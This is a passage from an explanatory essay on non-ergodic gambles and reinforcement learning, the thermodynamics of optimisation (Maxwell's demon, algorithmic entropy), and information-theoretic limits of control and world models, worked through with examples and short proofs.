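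Both approaches rely on outside help to make up for the world's lack of ergodicity. Cohen and colleagues compare this with parents, who try to keep a child's surroundings nearly ergodic, so that the child may break an arm but not a neck. Engineers similarly train a robot in a simulator that they can restart after each crash. The ergodicity that people arrange for these learners ends when the child leaves home or the robot leaves the simulator.

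### A gamble that is good on average

Ergodicity can also fail without any trap. In Peters's best-known example, you toss a fair coin each round, and your wealth grows by 50% on heads and shrinks by 40% on tails. The average factor per round is $(1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05$. But over many rounds you will get about as many heads as tails, and one of each multiplies your wealth by $1.5 \times 0.6 = 0.9$, which is a factor of $\sqrt{0.9} \approx 0.95$ per round.

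If you start with $100, the four possible results after two rounds are $225, $90, $90 and $36. Their average is $110.25, but three of the four are losses. After 1,000 rounds, the average over all possible histories is more than $10^{23}$ dollars, while the typical player has far less than a cent. Only about one player in 7,000 is ahead, and the wealth of those few accounts for almost all of the average.

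Staking only a fraction $F$ of your wealth each time changes the typical result. The average factor is $1 + 0.05F$, and the factor over time is $\sqrt{(1+0.5F)(1-0.4F)}$.

| Share of wealth staked | Average factor per round | Factor per round over time |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.0125 | 1.006 |
| 50% | 1.025 | 1.000 |
| 100% | 1.05 | 0.949 |

Someone who maximises the average stakes everything, while someone who maximises growth over time stakes 25% of their wealth. Maximising the expected logarithm of wealth gives the same 25%, a rule gamblers have known as the Kelly criterion since 1956.

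Economists usually model a cautious person as maximising the expected value of a *utility function*, which describes how much each level of wealth is worth to that person. Peters thinks this averages over copies of the person in parallel universes, whose winnings the person can never share, and that economists have therefore assumed ergodicity by mistake. In *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, Peters and Gell-Mann (2014) propose dropping the utility function and maximising growth over time. This amounts to maximising expected wealth when gains and losses are fixed sums, and the expected logarithm of wealth when they are fixed proportions of wealth. People who look cautious might then be facing a different kind of gamble.

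Many economists were unimpressed. Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility is a way of weighing possible outcomes before a choice, even one that is never repeated. It assumes nothing about averages over time, and it no more requires parallel universes than any other thought about what might happen. This seems right, and it undermines the claim that economics rests on a mathematical error.

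They also give a counterexample to growth as a goal. You start with $10,000 and choose between two processes that run for three rounds. Process A divides your wealth by 1,000 every round, so you are certain to end up with practically nothing. Process B multiplies it by 10 every round, except that one time in 10,000 it multiplies it by $10^{-200{,}000}$ instead. B has a more than 99.9% chance of leaving you with $10 million, but its expected growth rate is lower than A's, so following the growth rule means choosing A.

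A defender could answer that the rule is meant for long sequences, and this example has only three rounds. According to *The time interpretation of expected utility theory* (2018), an individual gambler's growth rate approaches the predicted one with a probability that tends to 1 over time. That is a fair reply, but it means accepting that the rule gives bad advice for some short sequences, and it leaves open how long is long enough. The trouble in this example comes from the logarithm, which falls without limit as wealth approaches zero. Someone who maximises the expected logarithm would reject any gamble that could leave them with nothing, however small the chance.

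*'Ergodicity Economics' is Pseudoscience* (Toda, 2023) compares the growth rule with expected utility for an investor who divides money between shares and a safe account. If shares return 4 percentage points more than the account on average, with a yearly standard deviation of 20%, the growth rule puts everything into shares. Under expected utility, the choice depends on the investor's attitude to risk, and someone twice as risk-averse as logarithmic utility implies would put half into shares. The two theories agree only when utility is logarithmic. Toda mainly objects that the growth rule has produced few testable predictions beyond problems like this one, and that it gives no answer for an investor who also earns and spends along the way.

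In the one notable experiment, neuroscientists in Copenhagen gave people about $150 and asked them to choose between gambles 312 times, first for fixed sums and then for fixed proportions of their wealth, or the other way round. The participants were more cautious with proportions, as Peters would expect. But Doctor and colleagues note that only ten of the rounds counted towards the payment, and that the consequences of a choice were much harder to work out with proportions. People tend to avoid gambles they can't work out, so the result doesn't clearly favour either theory.

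### Learning to gamble

Peters's point applies more strongly to reinforcement learning, because the standard algorithms maximise expected total reward and have no utility function to discourage risk. In *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments*, Baumann, Noorani and colleagues (2023) trained PPO, a widely used algorithm, to choose its stake in the gamble. Over 100 runs of 1,000 rounds, each starting with a wealth of 100, the trained agent's median final wealth was 0.00025. When they instead rewarded the agent for increases in the logarithm of its wealth, the median was 5,645, though the best fixed stake would typically have reached about 50,000.

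The first agent had learned to do well on average, which was its task. When Baumann and colleagues ran it a million times, its mean result was about 48,000, compared with about 16,000 for 100 runs of the cautious agent. The first agent's high mean came from a few enormous wins that 100 runs were unlikely to include.

Baumann and colleagues illustrate the same idea with a delivery robot in their 2026 paper. A direct route earns 90 points per trip but has a 1% chance of destroying the robot, and a safe route earns 80. The direct route is better on average for a single trip, at about 89 points, but much worse for a robot that is meant to keep working. That robot can expect to earn about 8,900 points before it is destroyed, and a robot on the safe route passes that total after 112 trips. But this is the problem of traps again, and expected reward handles it correctly when summed over enough trips.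 In the coin gamble, summing over more rounds only makes the reckless policy look better, so the gamble is the stronger argument for a different objective.

The logarithm works for the coin gamble because the researchers know its rules. For tasks with unknown rules, the 2023 paper describes a way to learn a suitable transformation from past returns. *Beyond expected value* (2025) instead leaves the rewards unchanged and adds an estimate of growth over time to the objective, with an adjustable weight. Other researchers make the agent face the same choice many times within one training episode, so that it experiences the consequences of repetition. All three methods learn to play the coin gamble profitably, but according to Baumann and colleagues they have been tried only on fairly simple tasks, such as landing a simulated spacecraft. Nobody yet has a principled way to measure how far a given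 task is from ergodic, so it is hard to tell how often the standard objective fails in practice.

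## How can anything be optimised if the laws of physics are reversible?

An agent that avoids traps and bad gambles still has to change the world, usually by bringing many possible starting states to a few preferred ones. Balls do something similar when they roll to the bottom of a valley, and so do builders when they finish a house. Yet taken literally, this should be impossible under the laws of physics. The exact state of an isolated system fixes its past as well as its future, so two different states can never turn into the same one.

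### Two accounts of optimisation

In *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, measures an outcome by how unlikely a random choice would be to do at least as well. He ranks the possible states by preference and takes

$$\log_2 \frac{\text{number of possible states}}{\text{number of states at least as good as the outcome}}.$$

A pack of 52 cards has about $8 \times 10^{67}$ possible orders. If you want one particular order and get it, you have exerted about 226 bits of optimisation. If you only want an ace on top, you need $\log_2 13 \approx 3.7$ bits.

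This measures results and reveals little about effort or skill. One commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* compares two ways of filling a file with ten million bits. Only two files alternate between 0 and 1 throughout, so producing one scores 9,999,999 bits, although the program is easy to write. Far more files contain a pleasant song, so composing one scores less. Yudkowsky replies that the alternating file looks easy only because people see the short program at once, and that it would be harder to find by trying files at random. Another commenter imagines an AI that wants a coin not to land heads. It scores at most about one bit, even if it vaporises the coin and then searches the universe to make sure.

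Yudkowsky's measure needs a preference ordering. *The ground of optimization* (2020), by the AI safety researcher Alex Flint, introduced the idea of an optimising system and defined it without such an ordering. An optimising system reaches a small target set from a wide range of states, called its *basin of attraction*, even if it is disturbed. Flint looks at the whole system because it is often impossible to separate the part that optimises from the part being optimised. For example, a tree grows back after losing a branch, but no part of it is "the optimiser".

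One of Flint's examples is a program that finds the square root of two. It starts with a guess $x$ and repeatedly moves it a small step downhill on the function $(x^2-2)^2$. A guess of 1 becomes 1.004, and eventually 1.41421. If someone overwrites the guess with 1.9 while the program is running, it still reaches the same value. Not every starting number works, although Flint suggests that any will. With his step size, a guess of 100 would diverge, and a guess of −1 would settle at the negative root. Both cases fit his more general remark that every basin has an edge.

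He also imagines a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, power, materials and a blueprint. If someone removes a few walls at night, the builders put them back the next day. A ball in a valley is a weaker case, because it rolls to the bottom from anywhere in the valley but a barrier would stop it. A robot designed to get the ball to the bottom could lift it over the barrier, though a single wrong bit in its memory might make it fail. Billiard balls in motion don't count as an optimising system, because moving one of them changes where they all come to rest.

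A reviewer of the essay points out that mathematicians already call Flint's target set an *attractor*. The conflict with physics is that an isolated system that obeys the exact laws of classical mechanics cannot have attractors of this kind.

### Why exact states cannot funnel into few

Flint describes his systems as "physically closed", so nothing outside the chamber can help. Consider a closed world with only four exact states. A ball is either high or low, and the air around it is either cold or warm. We would like a rule that sends all four states to "ball low, air cold". But someone who found the world in that state could not work out which of the four it had come from, so the rule isn't reversible. A reversible rule has to give each state a different successor, as this one does:

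| Now | Next |
|---|---|
| Ball high, air cold | Ball low, air warm |
| Ball low, air cold | Ball low, air cold |
| Ball low, air warm | Ball high, air cold |
| Ball high, air warm | Ball high, air warm |

This rule also conserves energy if the difference in energy between a high ball and a low ball equals the difference between warm air and cold air. The rule takes any set of states to a set of the same size.

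In a continuous system, a reversible rule can still act as a funnel. The rule "halve the number" is reversible, yet it squeezes the interval from 0 to 1 into half its length. *Liouville's theorem* rules out such shrinking for classical systems. The exact state of a classical system is a point in *phase space*, which has a coordinate for each component of every particle's position and momentum. If we follow all the points in some region as the system evolves, the region may stretch and twist, but the theorem guarantees that its volume stays the same. Friction looks like an exception only because descriptions that include it leave out the molecules it heats.

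### Where the ball's entropy goes

If we look only at the ball, the four-state world contains a kind of optimising system. When the air starts cold, the ball ends up low whether it started high or low. If both starting heights are equally likely, the ball loses one bit of entropy and the air gains one.

This works only once, though, because a ball that started high goes back up on the next step. To keep it down, we need more air. Suppose there are twenty cold cells of air and the ball interacts with a new one each time. We can then disturb the ball at random nineteen times after its first descent, and it will come back down every time, but each correction may warm one more cell. Once the cold cells run out, the ball no longer reliably comes back down. Flint accepts that his sealed chambers eventually fill with a uniform gas, and suggests either assuming an outside power source or applying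 the definition only up to some finite time.

A real ball loses far less entropy than its surroundings gain. If the ball could start anywhere in a bowl a metre wide, recording its starting position to the nearest thousandth of a millimetre would take about 40 bits. When it comes to rest at a known spot, the uncertainty about its position falls by roughly that much. A 100-gram ball that falls one metre releases about a joule of heat, which at room temperature adds about $3.5 \times 10^{20}$ bits of entropy to the ground and the air. The exact motions of their molecules still contain the information about where the ball started, but nobody could recover it.

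Coarse-graining explains why the ball stays down. Suppose a system has 100 exact states, grouped into ten cells by the ball's height. The bottom cell contains 91 states, because the air can hold the ball's lost energy in many ways, and the other nine cells contain one state each. A reversible rule can send all nine high states to the bottom in one step. It must also send nine of the bottom states up, so a ball at the bottom has about a 10% chance of jumping. For the real ball, the bottom has about $2^{3.5 \times 10^{20}}$ times as many exact states as the rim, so nobody will ever see it jump.

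But this creates a difficulty for Flint's definition, because it makes the definition depend on which variables we count. He says that the universe, which is heading for maximum entropy, is at best an extremely weak optimising system, because nearly all its possible states are already close to that target. By the same count, the ball in a sealed valley is also at best an extremely weak one, because the ball is at the bottom in nearly all the exact states of ball and air with the same total energy. The target is small only if we count the ball's positions and ignore the states of the air.

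### Why total entropy does not fall

The same ingredients lead to a version of the second law of thermodynamics. Daniel C's post on algorithmic thermodynamics gives a proof, which also appears in *Foundations of algorithmic thermodynamics* (Ebtekar and Hutter, 2023).

Divide phase space into cells. Let $\pi(x)$ be the volume of cell $x$, and let $P(x \to y)$ be the fraction of that volume that flows into cell $y$ in one step. By Liouville's theorem, the volume flowing into $y$ exactly fills it:

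$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,P(x \to y) = \pi(y).$$

Next, assume that the process is *Markovian*, meaning that the probabilities of the next cell depend only on the current one. Assume also that these probabilities are the fractions $P(x \to y)$. If the system is in cell $x$ with probability $\mu(x)$ before the step, it is in cell $y$ with probability $\nu(y) = \sum_x \mu(x)P(x \to y)$ afterwards.

Give each cell the entropy $\log_2 \frac{\pi(x)}{\mu(x)}$, which is high for cells that are large or improbable. Its average is the Shannon entropy, adjusted for cells of different sizes. A step from $x$ to $y$ then changes the entropy by

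$$\Delta = \log_2 \frac{\pi(y)}{\nu(y)} - \log_2 \frac{\pi(x)}{\mu(x)}.$$

Now average $2^{-\Delta}$ over all possible steps, assuming that every cell has some probability:

$$\sum_{x,y} \mu(x)P(x \to y)\,\frac{\pi(x)\,\nu(y)}{\mu(x)\,\pi(y)} = \sum_y \frac{\nu(y)}{\pi(y)} \sum_x \pi(x)P(x \to y) = \sum_y \nu(y) = 1.$$

The $\mu(x)$ cancels, and by Liouville's theorem the inner sum equals $\pi(y)$. Because $2^{-\Delta}$ is convex, its average is at least $2$ to the power of minus the average of $\Delta$. That power is therefore at most 1, so the average change in entropy cannot be negative. For example, if a system has probability 0.9 of being in the first of two equal cells, and it switches cells one time in ten, that probability falls to 0.82 and the entropy rises from 0.47 to 0.68 bits.

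The Markov assumption is what makes the past different from the future. Liouville's theorem can't do this, because it works equally well forwards and backwards in time. If the cells were single exact states of a deterministic system, every $P(x \to y)$ would be 0 or 1 and the entropy would never change. Reversible laws permit Markovian cells but don't guarantee them, although Daniel C describes the second law as a consequence of reversible physics. Ebtekar and Hutter say it is still an open problem when real systems have such cells, even approximately. They point to artificial systems, called multibaker maps, that are deterministic and reversible but have cells that behave exactly like a random process. So the proof shows that the second law is compatible with reversible laws, but it derives the second law from them only by also assuming something about how thoroughly matter mixes.

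### Three ways to lower the entropy of a part

If total entropy can't fall, an agent can lower the entropy of one part of the world only by compensating somewhere else. Daniel C lists three ways to do this. One is to expel heat into the environment, as the rolling ball does, and the builders when they turn food into work. The other two are easiest to see in a thought experiment by the physicist James Clerk Maxwell.

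A wall divides a box of gas in two, and a tiny being, *Maxwell's demon*, guards a door in the wall. The demon opens the door when a molecule approaches from the left and shuts it when one approaches from the right. Eventually all the gas is on the right, apparently without any work. But a molecule on the right may have started there or come through the door, and the sorted gas looks the same in both cases. Since the laws of physics are reversible, the two cases must still differ somewhere, and that difference is in the demon's memory.

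Ebtekar and Hutter split the process into two reversible steps. The demon first copies the state of the gas into an empty memory, then uses the copy to reset the gas. For 100 molecules, each equally likely to be on either side, the entropies in bits are as follows.

| Stage | Gas | Memory | Mutual information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| After copying | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
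| After resetting the gas | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The total is the entropy of the gas plus that of the memory, minus their mutual information, which would otherwise be counted twice. From the first row to the last, the demon moves the gas's entropy into its own memory, which is Daniel C's second way. His third way is the step from the middle row to the last, where an agent uses up mutual information it already has. No entropy rises anywhere during this step, but the agent had to get the information first, usually by measurement.

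The demon's information also becomes useless if the molecules move around before it acts, because its record no longer matches the gas. The mutual information then drops to zero and the total entropy rises to 200 bits. A demon that measures only some of the molecules can remove at most as many bits of entropy as it has learned.

The demon can't finish by wiping its memory without changing anything else, because that would send $2^{100}$ different states to one. It has to move the entropy into its surroundings, and Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy this takes. According to *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?* (Robertson and Prunkl, 2023), Maxwell himself thought that only our clumsiness keeps us from doing what the demon does. Scientists can now manipulate single molecules, but nobody has built an engine that beats the maximum efficiency that thermodynamics allows.

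### Entropy without probabilities

A demon with a full memory can't sort any more gas, so the entropy of its memory determines how much optimising it can still do. Daniel C argues that this entropy must be a fact about the memory itself. Shannon entropy, however, depends on a probability distribution, and two people may assign different distributions to the same memory. It would be strange if the demon's abilities changed when an onlooker learned something.

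Ebtekar and Hutter therefore use algorithmic entropy, in a version that the computer scientist Péter Gács proposed:

$$S(x) = K(x) + \log_2 \pi(x),$$

where $K(x)$ is the Kolmogorov complexity, or shortest program length, of cell $x$, and $\pi(x)$ is again its volume. Suppose a memory holds the first million binary digits of the number pi. They look random, but a short program can print them, so the demon could replace the digits with the program and have nearly a million bits free. If the memory instead holds a million coin tosses, it almost certainly can't be compressed.

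Shannon entropy and algorithmic entropy usually agree for an ordinary gas at equilibrium. They differ in Ebtekar and Hutter's example of a robot that tosses a hidden coin to decide whether to drain its battery. The robot can then do either a full charge's worth of work or none. Algorithmic entropy gives the right answer in each case, whereas Shannon entropy gives only the average, about half a charge's worth.

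Algorithmic entropy has its own second law. With probability greater than $1-\delta$, it falls between times $s$ and $t$ by less than

$$K(t-s) + \log_2(1/\delta)$$

plus a constant. These terms are tiny. For any length of time up to the age of the universe, measured in the smallest units physicists use, $K(t-s)$ is below about 219 bits. A drop of more than a further 1,000 bits has a probability below $2^{-1000}$. Ebtekar and Hutter also prove that a simple deterministic law can hardly change algorithmic entropy at all, so this law, too, relies on the randomness that comes from coarse-graining.

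One drawback is that no program can compute $K$. Ebtekar and Hutter argue that this is unavoidable. If people could prove that particular states had high entropy, a short program could search for such a state and print it. It could then print a second copy and use that to erase the first reversibly, which would remove the supposed entropy without transferring it elsewhere.

$K$ also depends on which computer runs the programs. Ebtekar and Hutter calculate that even if translating between two computers took 12 gibibytes of code, the entropies they gave would differ by at most $10^{-12}$ joules per kelvin. This is negligible for a glass of water, but 12 gibibytes is about $10^{11}$ bits, far more than the 100 bits in the demon's box, so algorithmic entropy is less objective for small systems. Ebtekar and Hutter expect real translations to be much shorter and hope to show that physics favours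 certain computers, but they haven't yet done so.

### Does entropy depend on the observer?

Maxwell thought that the difference between heat and work depends on the observer. Heat is the energy of molecular motion that we can't direct, but a being with finer control might. The twentieth-century physicist Edwin Jaynes likewise called entropy "anthropomorphic". Part of the disagreement is about what the probabilities stand for. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) lists several possibilities, including an observer's ignorance, the spread of states that a laboratory procedure produces, and a grouping of states that look alike on a large scale.

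Robertson and Prunkl discuss two people who seem to disagree about entropy. Someone removes a partition between two gases. Alice has membranes that let one gas through and block the other, but Bob can't tell the gases apart. For Bob, the mixing doesn't change the entropy. For Alice, it raises the entropy by about 5.8 joules per kelvin per mole, because at room temperature she could have used the mixing to get about 1,700 joules of work.

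Robertson and Prunkl conclude that entropy is relative to the operations someone can carry out, but not subjective. They compare it to the time between two events in special relativity, which depends on the reference frame, though everyone agrees on its value in each frame. Similarly, Bob can agree that anyone with Alice's membranes could extract the work. *Classical dynamical coarse-grained entropy* (2019) also relates entropy to an observer's abilities, using an "observational entropy" that describes what an observer with limited instruments could know. For some choices of coarse-graining, this quantity grows towards the ordinary thermodynamic entropy.

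Daniel C adds that knowledge is also physical. When an onlooker learns what is in the demon's memory, the onlooker's brain then shares information with that memory and could use it to help clear the memory. This seems a good answer to the worry about onlookers, since learning something changes what the onlooker can do but not what the demon can do. The argument still depends on a coarse-graining, because $K(x)$ describes a cell and someone has to choose the cells.

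### Is optimisation the same as lowering entropy?

Some optimisers aim for high entropy. A croupier who shuffles a new pack deliberately raises its entropy from zero to about 226 bits. If we count all orders equally, the croupier has achieved almost nothing, because nearly any order would do. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) discusses measures that start from a default distribution, such as what would happen if nobody acted. An untouched pack stays in order, so a well-shuffled one is extremely improbable by default and the croupier scores highly. But a ball rolls downhill by default, so its reaching the valley now scores zero. No single default distribution seems to give the natural answer in both cases.

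Lower entropy doesn't imply optimisation either. Eighteen grams of water lose about $2 \times 10^{24}$ bits of entropy when they freeze, whether or not ice is the goal, while sorting a pack of cards removes only 226. The reduction in entropy also doesn't depend on how good the target is. A machine that always left the cards in the worst possible order would lower their entropy just as much as one that always left them in the best.

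Yudkowsky deals with this by measuring entropy relative to preferences. Suppose a switch determines whether the world survives, and you don't know how it is set. You can force it to the right setting if you dump one bit of entropy elsewhere, perhaps as a photon sent into space. You care about the switch but not the photon, so by your standards the world has become more orderly. He concludes that if we cared equally about everything, the second law would rule out optimisation.

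An optimiser needs some part of the world that starts with low entropy, as well as preferences that ignore what happens to that part. A reversible rule only rearranges the exact states, so if all of them are equally likely at the start, they are all equally likely at the end. For every starting state that the rule improves, some other starting state gets worse, much as in the no-free-lunch theorems. In the four-state world, for example, cold air brings a high ball down and warm air sends a low ball up. Sending a photon into space works because space is dark and cold, so an incoming photon is unlikely.

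Whether a system counts as optimising also depends on the choice of coarse-graining. In the four-state world, someone who describes each state by the height of the ball sees an optimising system when the air is cold. Someone who records only whether there is exactly one unit of energy sees no change, because the rule conserves energy. With enough freedom to group states after the fact, anyone could find a target that a system has "hit". For example, if thirty coin tosses give a jumble of heads and tails, we could say that some mind wanted exactly that jumble and exerted 30 bits of optimisation to get it.

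Yudkowsky answers that positing a goal has to shorten our description of events. Specifying a jumbled sequence of 30 coin tosses as the goal takes about 30 bits and saves only the 30 bits needed to write down the tosses, so we gain nothing. If the same sequence comes up again the next day, the goal saves another 30 bits and adds almost nothing to the description.

This also shows where algorithmic entropy can mislead. If a magician puts every pack of cards into the same memorised but random-looking order, the pack's algorithmic entropy is about 226 bits before and after, as if the magician had done nothing. But the pack now shares 226 bits with the magician's memory, so their joint entropy has fallen by 226 bits, and the magician must have released at least that much entropy into the room.

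## How much must an optimiser know about what it changes?

Maxwell's demon can sort a gas only because its memory holds a record of the molecules, but a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley without anything tracking it. So optimisation only sometimes needs information about what it changes. Touchette and Lloyd (2000) proved a theorem that separates the two cases in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*.

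### A guessing game

Suppose a computer secretly picks one of the 32 five-bit strings, all equally likely, and a player enters a string. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants to make the output as predictable as possible, which means lowering its entropy from the initial 5 bits.

A *blind* policy chooses its action without information about the initial state. The best blind policy here is to enter a fixed string, such as 11111. This makes 00000 twice as likely as before and 11111 impossible, so the entropy falls slightly. A *sighted* policy uses information about the state. If the player can see the first few bits, she can copy those and fill in the rest with ones.

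| Bits the player sees | Entropy of the output | Entropy removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.938 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 4.851 | 0.149 |
| 2 | 4.637 | 0.363 |
| 3 | 4.108 | 0.892 |
| 4 | 2.829 | 2.171 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 |

Let $X$ be the initial state, $A$ the action and $Y$ the final state. The Touchette–Lloyd theorem is

$$H(X) - H(Y) \;\le\; B + I(X;A),$$

where $I(X;A)$ is the mutual information between the initial state and the action, and $B$ is the largest reduction in entropy that any blind policy can achieve from any starting distribution. In this game $B$ is 1 bit. If the computer picked only 00000 or 11111, with equal probability, a player who always entered 11111 would make the output certain. *Proof Explained*, a guide to the theorem, shows that no other starting distribution lets a blind policy do better.

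Touchette and Lloyd describe the result as a zero-sum game in which each bit of information removes at most one extra bit of entropy. This limit holds for the total, but a single bit can exceed it. In the table, the fifth bit removes 2.83 bits of entropy, which is possible only because the first four removed so little.

### The proof

Collect all the cases in which the policy takes some particular action $a$. The initial states in these cases follow the distribution $p(x \mid a)$. A blind policy that always took action $a$, starting from that distribution, would produce exactly the same outcomes, so the entropy can't fall by more than $B$:

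$$H(X \mid A=a) - H(Y \mid A=a) \le B.$$

Averaging over the actions gives $H(X \mid A) - H(Y \mid A) \le B$. Knowing the action can't make the outcome more uncertain on average, so $H(Y) \ge H(Y \mid A)$, and therefore

$$H(X) - H(Y) \;\le\; H(X) - H(Y \mid A) \;\le\; H(X) - H(X \mid A) + B \;=\; I(X;A) + B.$$

The proof needs $B$ to cover every starting distribution, because seeing part of the state changes the distribution that the action works on. *Proof Explained* illustrates this with a harsher game, in which a wrong guess makes the computer output one of the 31 strings other than 00000 at random. Suppose the computer picks one of two strings, neither of them 00000, with equal probability. A player who sees which one it picked has one bit of information and removes one bit of entropy. A blind player can do no better than enter one of the two every time, which raises the entropy by 2.48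 bits. If $B$ covered only this distribution, it would be $-2.48$ and the theorem would be false. But when the computer is certain to pick one particular string, a blind player can keep the entropy at zero, so $B$ is 0.

An observer can also use the theorem in reverse, to infer from a policy's results alone that it must have information. In the original game, the player who sees four bits removes 2.17 bits of entropy, so an observer can infer that she has at least 1.17 bits of information. If the computer picks only strings that end in 1, she removes all 4 bits of entropy, and the observer can infer that she has at least three bits of information. In the harsher game, the observer can infer all four from the same experiment.

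### How close real controllers get

Some controllers reach the limit. Suppose a switch is equally likely to be on or off, and a controller can either flip it or leave it alone. Flipping only exchanges the two states, so $B$ is 0. A controller with a perfect sensor uses one bit of information to remove one bit of entropy. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, it provides 0.53 bits of information, and the controller removes 0.53 bits of entropy. But if the switch starts in the off state nine times in ten, the same sensor provides 0.21 bits, and a controller that acts on every reading removes no entropy.

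Touchette and Lloyd (2004), in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, also simulated the control of a chaotic system, $x_{n+1} = r x_n(1 - x_n)$. With $r$ near 3.78, $x$ jumps around unpredictably between 0 and 1. The controller tries to hold $x$ near 0.74 by adjusting $r$ slightly at each step. Every available adjustment increases uncertainty, because the system stretches any small interval of possible values by a factor of about 1.5 per step. So $B$ is negative, and the controller needs about 0.59 bits of information per step just to keep its uncertainty from growing. Keeping $x$ within an interval requires measuring it with a resolution of about two-thirds of the interval's width.

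Across about 10,000 trajectories for each of four target values, the controller came close to the theoretical limit when its sensor rounded readings to a grid, but did clearly worse when the sensor had normally distributed noise. According to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis from entropy to other convex measures of cost.

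### An agent and its blind double

The usual account of Maxwell's demon assumes the second law of thermodynamics and derives from it how much entropy the demon must produce in handling information. Wentworth and Lorell wanted a theorem that didn't assume the second law. Their *do-divergence theorem* compares an agent with a blind double, which takes each action as often as the agent does but chooses without observing its environment.

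Let $O$ be what the agent observes, $A$ its action and $S$ the outcome. Let $P$ be the distribution that the agent produces and $Q$ the one that its double produces:

$$P(o,a,s) = P(o)\,P(a \mid o)\,P(s \mid o,a), \qquad Q(o,a,s) = P(o)\,P(a)\,P(s \mid o,a).$$

These differ only in the middle factor, so everything else cancels in their KL divergence:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{o,a,s} P(o,a,s)\,\log_2 \frac{P(a \mid o)}{P(a)} = I(A;O).$$

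Looking only at the outcome and ignoring $O$ and $A$ can't make two distributions easier to tell apart. This gives the theorem:

$$D(P_S \,\|\, Q_S) \le I(A;O).$$

Suppose the demon moves all $n$ molecules to the right-hand side of the box. If its double opens and shuts the door at random, each molecule is equally likely to end up on either side. Every sorted arrangement is then $2^n$ times as probable with the demon as with its double, so the divergence is $\log_2 2^n = n$ bits. The demon's actions must therefore share at least $n$ bits of information with its observations.

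The proof doesn't use the second law, but the figure of $n$ bits depends on physics. If someone could build a trapdoor that let molecules through only from left to right and never jammed, the blind double could leave the trapdoor in place and sort the gas too. The divergence would then be zero, and the demon wouldn't need to know anything.

The do-divergence theorem can give a better estimate than the Touchette–Lloyd theorem. In the original guessing game, it shows that the player who sees four bits has at least 1.64 bits of information, while the Touchette–Lloyd theorem gives a minimum of 1.17. However, the observer has to know which actions the player takes and what those actions would do if the player chose them blindly.

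### Goals other than low entropy

Lowering entropy is a strange goal for many agents. A good poker player with a fairly strong hand should sometimes raise, sometimes call and sometimes fold, because opponents can exploit anyone who always does the same thing. A 2026 extension of the Touchette–Lloyd theorem therefore allows any *goal distribution* $g$ over outcomes, and measures failure by the KL divergence from the goal to the actual distribution, $D(g \,\|\, P)$.

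We can see why this needs a correction term by comparing the agent with its blind double. The agent's advantage is

$$D(g \,\|\, Q) - D(g \,\|\, P) = D(P \,\|\, Q) + \sum_y \big(g(y) - P(y)\big) \log_2 \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)},$$

where $P$ and $Q$ are now the two distributions over outcomes. By the do-divergence theorem, $D(P \,\|\, Q)$ is at most the mutual information. The sum is the correction, which disappears if the agent hits its goal exactly.

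For example, suppose it rains half the time and an agent has an errand to run. It can take an umbrella, go without one or stay at home. It succeeds if it goes out with the right equipment for the weather, and its goal is to succeed every time. A blind agent can succeed at most half the time, which leaves it 1 bit from its goal. An agent that succeeds 99% of the time is 0.01 bits from its goal, so its advantage is 0.99 bits. If its mistakes are split evenly between wet and dry days, the mutual information between its actions and the weather is only 0.92 bits. This is less than the advantage, so the theorem would be false without a correction.

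The original theorem gives no useful bound here. A blind agent that always stays at home makes failure certain, which removes the full bit of entropy, so $B$ is 1. The agent that succeeds 99% of the time removes only 0.92 bits, so the theorem implies only that its information is at least $-0.08$ bits, which is true of any agent. The extension avoids this problem because it doesn't count reliable failure as success. It can also be easier to compute. The original $B$ is a maximum over all starting distributions, which can be hard to find, whereas a simple iterative procedure can find the best blind score for a given goal, provided that some action has a chance of producing each desired outcome.

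### Why information is not yet a world model

A *world model* is something an agent could use to predict the effects of its actions. Mutual information with the current state doesn't guarantee a world model. In the guessing game, a player who sees all five bits could enter the opposite of each one. Her action would share five bits of information with the state, but it would never match the state, and she would do worse than the best blind player.

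Information can also be useful without any prediction. Earplugs reduce noise without measuring it, while noise-cancelling headphones measure the incoming sound and play its inverse. The headphones have a lot of information about the sound at each moment, but they don't need information about where it came from or what would happen if someone moved the source. *Proof Explained* lists as an open problem whether a theorem like Touchette and Lloyd's could show that a policy models the dynamics of its environment as well as its state.

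An influential earlier attempt was Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's *good regulator theorem* of 1970, often summarised as "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that it proves much less. Under several strong assumptions, it shows that an agent that minimises the entropy of its environment has a deterministic policy, which is then interpreted as a model. But the policy could be to take the same action in every state. If the computer in the guessing game always responded to 11111 with 00000, a player who entered 11111 every time would be a perfect regulator, though it would be odd to say that she had a model of the computer.

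### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues prove a stronger result by requiring the agent to achieve many different goals. They assume that the environment has finitely many states and that the agent can always see which one it is in. The next state depends only on the current state and action, with probabilities that never change. The agent has at least two actions and can get from any state to any other. This last assumption rules out traps, and much of reinforcement learning makes the same kind of assumption.

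The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions deterministically. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between such sequences, and its *depth* is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's probability of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the highest possible probability.

To see how such an agent reveals what it knows, imagine a robot with a button that opens a door 70% of the time. We ask it to press the button 100 times and give it a choice of targets. It can raise its left arm first and then aim for at most 50 openings, or raise its right arm and aim for more than 50. A competent robot raises its right arm. If we repeat the request with higher thresholds, it switches to its left arm at around 70, and from this we can work out how often the button works. The same method recovers the probability $p$ of any transition,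 with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

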